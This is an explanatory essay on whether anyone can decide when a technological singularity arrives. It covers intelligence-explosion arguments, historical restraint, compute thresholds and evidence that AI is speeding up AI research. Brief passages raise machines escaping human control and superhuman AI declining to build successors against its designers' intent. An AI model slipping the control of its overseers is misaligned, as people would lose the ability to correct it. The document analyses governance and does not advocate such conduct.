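# Whether anyone can decide the timing and governance of a technological singularity

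## What is a technological singularity, and what would it mean to decide when it comes?

A technological singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1960s and the 1990s, and for a long time people mostly argued about whether and when it would come. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly asked for the means to slow the automation of AI research, the step with which most accounts of the singularity begin. Their request makes sense only if people can choose the timing. Whether they can depends a good deal on what "singularity" and "decide" mean.

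### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The core argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) opened by claiming that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often leave out this condition, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the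 last thing we ever invent*.

Good (1962) had already argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. For a little more, they could reach "the baby Newton and better", which they could then teach to design its own successor.

Getting from "better machines" to "explosion" requires a further premise, that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who defends the idea, made the premise explicit by comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction and saying that each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers *r* others, the *n*th round brings *rⁿ* new ones. If *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth round brings more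 than a hundred improvements, but if *r* is 0.9, the process ends after about ten in total, including the first. Good's definition doesn't fix the value of *r*, which depends on how hard AI research is and has to be determined empirically.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its name. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that join people closely to machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Any of these would bring the singularity, because once something smarter than people drives progress, history reaches "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge credited the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of accelerating progress as approaching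 "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, though, while Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster of a date. In a 2005 book, which MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), still puts it at around 2045. The reasoning rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. By his count a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the later book as it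 had in 2005. He also expects people to connect their brains to AI, which is why he thinks they will be able to keep up. (Vinge, by contrast, expected the human era to end.)

Cheap computing only loosely supports a particular date for the singularity. Kurzweil ties the date to hardware a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The research group AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the singularity should not happen until then, since the changes he predicts for the early 2030s already seem disruptive enough.

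### Three claims under one name

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil described different things, which Yudkowsky sorted into three claims. Kurzweil's claim, accelerating change, is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change the next decades hold. Good's is the intelligence explosion. Vinge's, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, is that minds smarter than ours will make a future we cannot foresee. The modest versions of these claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends the present curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds would not change the curve, which contradicts the intelligence explosion, and that a human forecaster can predict what such minds will do, which contradicts the event horizon.

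What anyone could decide depends on which claim is true. If there is only accelerating change, no particular event triggers the singularity, and anyone deciding its timing or governance would have to change a trend to which a great many inventors, investors and customers contribute. Handing AI research over to machines would trigger an intelligence explosion, and a company can choose whether to do that. If the future beyond that point is also unforeseeable, the company still has that choice, but nobody can say with much confidence how going ahead in 2028 would turn out compared with going ahead in 2040.

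The explosion is also the most disputed of the three. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 53% gave at least even odds to an intelligence explosion, defined as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. It also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an explosion is possible but a slower ramp-up is more likely, with AI becoming a little more useful to AI research each year. A slower ramp-up could still end with machines surpassing people, but it would give people more chances to intervene along the way.

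A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. The philosopher Bostrom (1998) used nearly the same definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, specifying that it covers scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time.

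Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. AI companies disagree about how much of this work AI must do for the term to apply. Some count any contribution from AI to the next model, as ABC News reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), while others reserve the term for systems that work without people. Under the loose definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, since programmers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next, but under the strict definition it has not begun. A law against "recursive self-improvement" would therefore ban either a common practice or something nobody has done, depending on the definition it used.

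In December 2026 AI is somewhere between those two definitions. The best models can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, but people still set most of the goals. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. By March 2028 the company aims to have an automated AI researcher that can choose its own questions. Its rival Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, by which it meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement from July, says that the world's leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI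 research". Its 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

### What "decide" can mean

Companies already talk about the timing as something to decide. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote of "global decisions" such as whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement. But "decide when it comes" can mean at least five different things, some far harder than others.

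Predicting the date of a singularity is different from deciding it. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change when it happens. Unlike eclipse forecasts, though, forecasts of the singularity include guesses about what people will choose to do. When Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule", the schedule is a trend line made of the investments and inventions of many people, who could have acted otherwise.

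Choosing a date is the most demanding way to decide when a singularity comes. Someone would have to hold it back until the chosen year and then bring it about, and nobody can schedule a scientific discovery. They would also have to know where the threshold lies. Vinge expected the event that triggered the singularity to surprise even the researchers involved, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that developers could cross the threshold without realising it. Even a government that controlled every laboratory might therefore be years early or late.

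Delaying the singularity only requires making it come later than it otherwise would have. Most current proposals aim for delay. They include a pause, which halts the training or release of more capable models, and pacing the frontier, which deliberately slows the improvement of frontier models without halting it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026, in a passage that Scientific American quoted, that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. Having that option would not in itself delay the singularity, because a government or a group of companies could develop the means to pause and never use them. Even a successful delay would be hard to prove, since nobody can observe when the singularity would have come without interference.

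Preventing a technological singularity means delaying it forever. Every later generation would have to renew the decision, with better computers and more knowledge than the one before. Vinge thought competition made prevention impossible, whatever governments wanted.

Shaping the terms, by contrast, means influencing how the singularity arrives, including who controls the first superintelligent systems, what safeguards they have, and who shares in the gains. Vinge doubted that the singularity could be prevented, but he held that people remain free to set the initial conditions, as a small push can determine where an avalanche runs. Good's condition that the machine be docile is one such term. Terms and timing affect each other, because people usually want a delay in order to get better terms, and a hurried arrival leaves less time to settle any. Still, a person can consistently believe that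 no one can control the date but that people can influence the terms.

### Four conditions for a real decision

It is easy to announce a decision about the singularity. For it to change when the singularity comes, four things have to be true.

1. The outcome depends on choices.
2. There is something to act on.
3. People can make the choice in time.
4. The choice binds everyone able to defy it.

To decide when a singularity comes, some person or group must be able to choose differently, and the result must then differ. This is a stronger condition than the timing depending on people's choices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and said that what happens next depends on whether the technical trend continues and on what people choose to do if it does. That could be true even if nobody decides the outcome, just as a traffic jam depends entirely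 on drivers' choices though no driver decides to have one. Good came to see AI in much this way. In biographical notes he wrote for an award in 1998, which Barrat later found, he suspected that the word "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction". He compared humanity to lemmings and thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines from taking over.

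Having something to act on means having something that officials or companies can observe and limit. Speed limits work because a speed gun can measure a car's speed. Progress in AI can't be measured so directly, so a rule needs a stand-in, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or the share of research that a company hands over to machines. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. On that account, this condition is not yet met.

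A choice comes in time if it takes effect while people can still alter the course of events. How long they have depends on which of the three claims about the singularity is right. If the change is gradual, legislators might get several attempts at a workable rule. But Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine, and no parliament can act that quickly. *What is the Singularity?*, from the futurist site Transpolitica, concludes that any managing has to happen before superintelligent AI emerges, because afterwards it will probably be too late.

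To meet the last condition, a decision to delay has to bind only those who could build a frontier model and those who might buy, steal or copy their way into that group during the delay. If even one capable developer is not bound and wants to continue, the others' restraint may still delay a singularity by some months, but beyond that it mostly changes who reaches it first.

Shaping the terms on which a singularity arrives can require less control over others than deciding when it comes. A single company can choose safeguards for its own models without binding anyone else. Those safeguards may have some influence if the company is ahead of its rivals, but they will not apply to its rivals' models.

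### Power and standing

All four conditions are about whether a decision would work, not whether the people making it have any right to make it.

Suppose one resident of a block of flats holds the only key to the boiler room. That resident has power, because only they can turn off everybody's heating in January. Most people would say that the neighbours who would be left cold are still entitled to a voice in the decision, even though they have no key. This entitlement is standing, a rightful claim to take part in a decision whether or not one is able to make or block it. The keyholder also has standing as a resident, but holding the key doesn't by itself justify deciding for the whole building.

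The power to decide and the standing to decide can belong to different people. If the few companies able to build frontier models privately agreed to stop for two years, and kept to it, they might meet all four conditions without having asked anyone whom the delay would harm or protect. A vote of all humanity would have a far better claim to legitimacy but would change nothing if the developers ignored it. In a September 2026 post quoted by ABC News, OpenAI wrote that any decision to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and how, has to rest on whether people can stay in control and on "informed democratic choices" about what might be gained and lost. OpenAI thereby acknowledged the standing of people who have no say in when it starts its next training run.

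## Would superhuman AI arrive whatever anyone decided?

Nobody can decide when a singularity comes unless its coming depends on what people choose. Some writers think it doesn't. On their view, if superhuman AI is possible at all, someone will build it, and a law against it can at most change who. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Superhuman AI is possible.
2. Each step towards it gives whoever takes the step an economic or military advantage.
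3. If one developer holds back, another is able and willing to go ahead.
4. Scientific research continues.
5. Therefore someone will build superhuman AI, whatever anyone else decides.

### Competition and the long run

The claims about advantage and rivalry come from Vinge. He allowed that thinking machines might be impossible, citing arguments against them by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. But he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government were "in deadly fear of it". He argued that automation gives such an advantage in commerce, war and even art that forbidding its advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A ban can even make cheating more attractive, because anyone who breaks it has fewer rivals.

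Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, made a more general claim called the technological completion conjecture. If "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He argued that neglecting a technology only postpones the capability, because either people reach it by another route, or instruments and general knowledge improve until even a tiny effort is enough. Suppose the world banned AI research but kept making better computers and studying the brain. If the conjecture is true, AI would get easier to build each year, until some small group managed it.

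Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might never develop a technology they could build, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on superhuman AI would aim for the second outcome. Anyone who believes such a ban could hold therefore already rejects the conjecture, and citing it to them only restates the disagreement.

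The condition that research continues is easier to accept. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that giving up technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere, which would do so much harm that it would itself be a catastrophe. He thought that giving up particular dangerous lines of research could still make sense.

In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom wrote that when some countries stood still, others kept developing until they could invade the laggards or force them to reform. A singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, would be an exception because it would have no outside competitor. The argument for inevitability therefore depends on the present rivalry continuing.

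### Inventions that several people made at once

Much of the evidence that someone else is always ready to go ahead comes from the history of invention. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) collects some of the best examples. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design the same day. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. The technology writer Kelly (2010) reasoned that if invention converges in this way, replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

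Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that aims to automate the whole economy, apply this to AI. They estimate that there was first enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

Bell and Gray are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but much weaker evidence about prohibition, since nobody was trying to stop either of them. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out everything that nobody invented. People don't always develop an invention as soon as they could. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. Weavers worked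 for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733.

Vinge thought people could set the initial conditions, though he warned that it may be hard to tell which ones are right. He wanted researchers to take connecting people to computers and networks as seriously as AI, since it might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence. But he also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous one. If he was right, people can set only conditions that don't reduce a machine's performance much.

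### Prevention as a "defeater"

The philosopher David Chalmers made a more careful argument for superintelligence, one that allows for a decision to stop. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued that there will be human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than any person within decades of that, and superintelligence within decades more. Each step carries the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a general loss of interest in building AI, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

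Chalmers's definition of a defeater is narrower than it looks. If it included anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion would be nearly empty, since it would only mean that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. A ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level, for example, would not count as a defeater, because it would mean that the capacity was never there. Such a ceiling would make his argument fail.

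Of all the obstacles to a singularity, Chalmers was inclined to think defeaters the most serious, ahead of limits to intelligence and diminishing returns. He also held that nothing internal to the study of AI could rule them out. Whether people will hold back is a question about motives and politics, and an expert on machine learning has no special authority on it. He did doubt that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. (He mentioned, too, that machines smarter than people might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw that it wasn't in their interest.)

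Vinge was confident that competition would always overcome prevention. That comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and human choices make little difference to what people build. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, AI start-up co-founder Luke Drago accuses them of technological determinism. He grants that technological forces are powerful, but calls the belief that they settle everything "more akin to faith than law", because people have steered technology before. The completion conjecture does not need the strong form of determinism. Bostrom accepted that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all.

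Incentives are the usual way to defend determinism without the faith: nobody has to build the machine, but the rewards are so large that somebody will. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, attacked this step. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, pointed out that people barely pursue any of the technologies they could. Some have no value to anyone, and she put superintelligence among these if it would probably destroy the world when its owners used it. They might still build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would be pulling them. (Formal models of racing turn partly on this point.)

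Grace also listed valuable technologies whose research or uptake seemed to her much slower than it could be, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

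The list mixes things that nobody has done with things that people do less than they could, such as nuclear power, which supplies most of France's electricity. The economic values were Grace's guesses, though her colleagues at AI Impacts have since put rough figures on a few. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* summarises case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It puts the value at stake in the hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. So people do sometimes forgo very valuable things. Still, a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, whereas Vinge's argument concerns advantages that one side can keep from the other.

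The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled the longest catalogue, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of them not yet analysed. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he described nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He argued that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt machines get little attention, and because people easily assume afterwards that the machines could never have worked. Some of them could not have worked, and officials stopped other projects because of infighting or to save money rather than out of caution.

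States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they undertook or considered. That is an impressive record of limiting who has the bomb, but someone still built it, and the first arrival is what matters with a singularity.

### Four attempts at restraint

Recombinant DNA is the mildest case. In July 1974 a committee of biologists under Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off some experiments that joined the DNA of different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous bacteria. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with safety rules that grew stricter with the risk, though they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. No breach of the moratorium came to light. The later US rules bound only researchers who took federal money, and in 1977 it emerged that a team in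 San Francisco had used a gene carrier before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. But the biologists had little reason to cheat, since they were giving up months of work rather than the whole field.

Germline editing changes genes that a child will pass on to its own children. A European convention of 1997 forbids it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering trials of it. Chinese ministry rules of 2003 prohibited it but carried no serious penalties. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his small team had edited to resist HIV, and a third child from an edited embryo was born later. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then added the offence to its criminal law. Over the next five years no other researcher announced such a birth.

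Grace finds it notable that countries avoided genetically manipulating humans without any explicit agreement, although doing so might have made them more competitive. Barnett and colleagues respond to a similar example, human cloning, by arguing that its advantage would take decades or centuries to appear, so we can learn little from one generation of restraint about technologies that bring immediate benefits.

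The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union, one of its founders, committed the worst known breach. After signing, the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme, even though the United States had given up its own in 1969. The Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The convention has never had inspectors, and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons plant.

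The United States restrained supersonic airliners through domestic decisions. Congress cut off money for an American one in 1971 over its cost, its noise and fears for the atmosphere, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France built Concorde anyway and flew it from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic, while the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. The ban didn't prevent supersonic airliners, but it denied them most of their possible routes. It is hard to say how much the ban contributed to their disappearance, because Concorde also burned a lot of fuel and sold badly. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban.

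| | What people gave up | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who was able to do it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some months of research | Hardly | A small community of biologists | Safer versions of the same experiments |
| Germline editing | Little so far | Not until someone announced a birth | Many laboratories | Screening embryos for disease |
| Biological weapons | A weapon that is slow and hard to aim | Hardly | Any state with a drug industry | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
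| Supersonic airliners | A few hours a flight | Yes, and hear it | A few aircraft makers | Ordinary jets |
| Frontier AI | Very large commercial and military gains | Large data centres, yes; research on methods, no | A few companies, with others behind them | Weaker AI, for some purposes |

In all four cases people didn't give up much, or could get most of what they wanted another way. The number of actors and how easily others could see what they were doing seem to explain how well each restraint held better than they explain why people accepted it. For example, nobody could secretly fly faster than sound over Ohio, but the Soviet Union hid an industry for two decades.

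Frontier AI has few developers, and the largest training runs need buildings that are hard to hide, but abstaining would mean giving up a lot. Barnett and colleagues point out that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job, whereas AI has no such substitute. They argue that AI that only assists people is a poor substitute for AI that replaces them, because somebody has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, while a manufacturer could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago thinks people can develop a real alternative, AI that keeps them in work, much as engineers developed renewable energy. If so, restraint would require less sacrifice, but someone has to build that alternative first.

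Maas also thinks AI lacks most of the features that made past technologies easier to restrain. Developers have tended to drop projects that needed many years of work before they earned anything, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they develop the next.

Restraint would also have to be more reliable for superhuman AI than in any of the four examples. He Jiankui's breach led to the birth of three children and went no further. If the first superhuman machine can set off an intelligence explosion, a single breach may be enough to make a restraint fail, even if it holds ninety-nine times in a hundred. Of the four examples, only the 1974 moratorium has no known breach, and it lasted seven months.

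A breach might take a long time, however. AI Impacts, in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, argues that regulation prevents innovation much more easily than it prevents copying. Inventing something takes capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that flout international rules tend not to attract innovators. Copying is easier because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefits. So Vinge's warning that someone else will get there first is much stronger if they can copy a frontier model than if they have to invent one.

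### Coming eventually and coming on a fixed date

If the argument for inevitability succeeds, superhuman AI will arrive eventually whatever people do. The date could still depend on their choices, just as doctors can delay death even though it is inevitable.

A ban that stops only the leading AI developer delays AI by roughly the time the next one needs to catch up, and a ban on every capable developer delays it for as long as the ban holds. Either delay could last months or decades. Yet people easily go from believing that nobody can stall AI forever to treating any possible delay as no time at all, which Grace describes as a bad mental habit.

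The atomic bomb is a useful comparison. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government, correctly, that such a weapon was possible. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that he could not have told it the first test was six years away. People's decisions could still change the date. The United States chose to launch a crash programme, and spies inside it helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom cites an estimate that, without the spies, the Soviet bomb would have come within another year or two.

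Even a small shift in timing can change what the world looks like when a technology arrives. Bostrom argued that even if every possible technology were certain to come, the order would still matter, because a defence does more good if it comes before the weapon. Determinists can accept this. Barnett and colleagues write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", so they accept that barriers can delay it. Their essay ends with an appeal for software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which assumes that the engineers' work can bring the date forward.

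## What sets the speed of AI progress, and which parts of it can be limited?

People who want to change when a singularity comes have to change something that drives AI progress. Developers improve models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, and AI systems now do a growing part of this research. Limiting one of these inputs may slow progress much less than expected if the others can still grow.

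### Computing power and better methods

Training compute and algorithmic progress multiply each other. Suppose a company doubles the number of operations it uses to train a model, and also finds a method that gets the same result from a third as many operations. The new model will be about as capable as one that the company could have made with the old method and six times the compute. Researchers call the product effective compute:

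effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated efficiency gains by comparing how many operations image-recognition programs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how fast computer chips improve, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

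Such comparisons are harder for today's general-purpose models, because most tests become too easy within a few years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical model that puts many tests and AI models on a single scale. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year (a round number for illustration), alongside the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms show how much each contributes: ln 4 is about 1.39 and ln 6 about 1.79, for a total of 3.18. If governments froze training compute and nothing else changed, about 56% of the growth rate (1.79/3.18) would remain, and a year's worth of progress would take about 21 months. In two years, a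 capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶/6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which many more developers could afford.

The 56% depends heavily on the sixfold estimate. At the rate that Hernandez and Brown found, a freeze would leave only 27%. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that Hernandez and Brown's estimate could itself change by around a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task used for comparison. Old methods need only a little more compute than new ones on an easy task but might need far more on a hard one, so the apparent saving grows with the task's difficulty.

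A good objection to this calculation is that research on algorithms also needs compute. Researchers test ideas by training models, and they don't have enough chips to test all their ideas. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), even though he thinks algorithmic progress has mattered more than training compute for recent gains in capability. If freezing a company's entire stock of chips cut its yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to threefold, 35% of the original growth rate would remain rather than 56%.

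That reply works for a freeze on chips but not for a cap on the size of a training run, which would leave a company's other chips available for experiments and might even free up more. People call both of these "compute limits", but a freeze on chips would probably slow AI much more.

### Models that fall under the threshold

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he also thinks a developer with no limits on its internal research could stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

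Rising efficiency is a problem for lawmakers because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model by a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked them to lower it to 10²⁵. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, after which legislators would need to cut again. Each cut would also cover more developers, many of them far from the frontier.

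A law that requires some companies to publish safety plans can select them by a measure of size such as revenue, but a law that caps capability can't, because a company's revenue is a poor predictor of how capable its next model will be.

### When AI does the research

So far the arithmetic has treated algorithmic progress as something that arrives at a steady rate. Recursive self-improvement would change the rate. A simplified version of the equation that economists use for research shows how:

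growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R* / *A^β*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is the amount of useful research, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip researchers, and progress slows unless hiring keeps up with the increasing difficulty.

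If AI does the research, *R* depends on *A*, because a company with better methods can run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips. Suppose *R* grows as *A^α*. The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A^(α−β)*

If *α* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next come faster. If they are equal, growth is steady. If *α* is smaller, AI still helps, but the speed-up fades. Yudkowsky's condition for a chain reaction, that each improvement must trigger more than one other, amounts to *α* being larger than *β*.

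Suppose *α* is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 or 21 months. In practice, developers would reach some limit that the equation leaves out long before then, such as the minimum computation a task requires. If *β* is 1.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before (6, 8.5, 12 and then 17 months), so there is no explosion.

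Nobody knows *α* or *β* well, but policy can affect *α*. If AI researchers have to test their ideas on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their number may mostly make them wait longer to run tests. In that case, a freeze on chips could make progress slow down instead of accelerate, even without any rule about who or what does the research.

Something similar applies to every part of research that AI doesn't speed up. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers each shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Readers discussed whether this meant eight times as much research in comments on an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR. One pointed out that if coding used to take half of a person's day, and each result needs coding and other work in fixed proportion, even instant coding can only double the output. Since the amount of code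 rose eightfold, engineers must be using code more freely than before. Similarly, another reader said their team tested more product ideas but found good ones about as often.

### Has progress already sped up?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

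The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When the data included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

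The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Some of the redacted material concerned bottlenecks, which would determine whether the speed-up continues. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that conclusion against the redacted evidence.

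In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump in early 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who measure the pace of AI using released models may therefore notice a change some months late.

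A faster pace doesn't necessarily mean that AI is speeding up its own development. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90% for the frontier as a whole. Nobody credited it to AI doing research, since the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025, so perhaps it got the same one-time boost about a year after OpenAI.

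If the boost came once, Anthropic's scores should now rise along a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI's research is speeding up further AI progress, the line should keep bending upwards. A year of data is not much for telling which is happening, and METR's own view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 partly supports nostalgebraist's argument.

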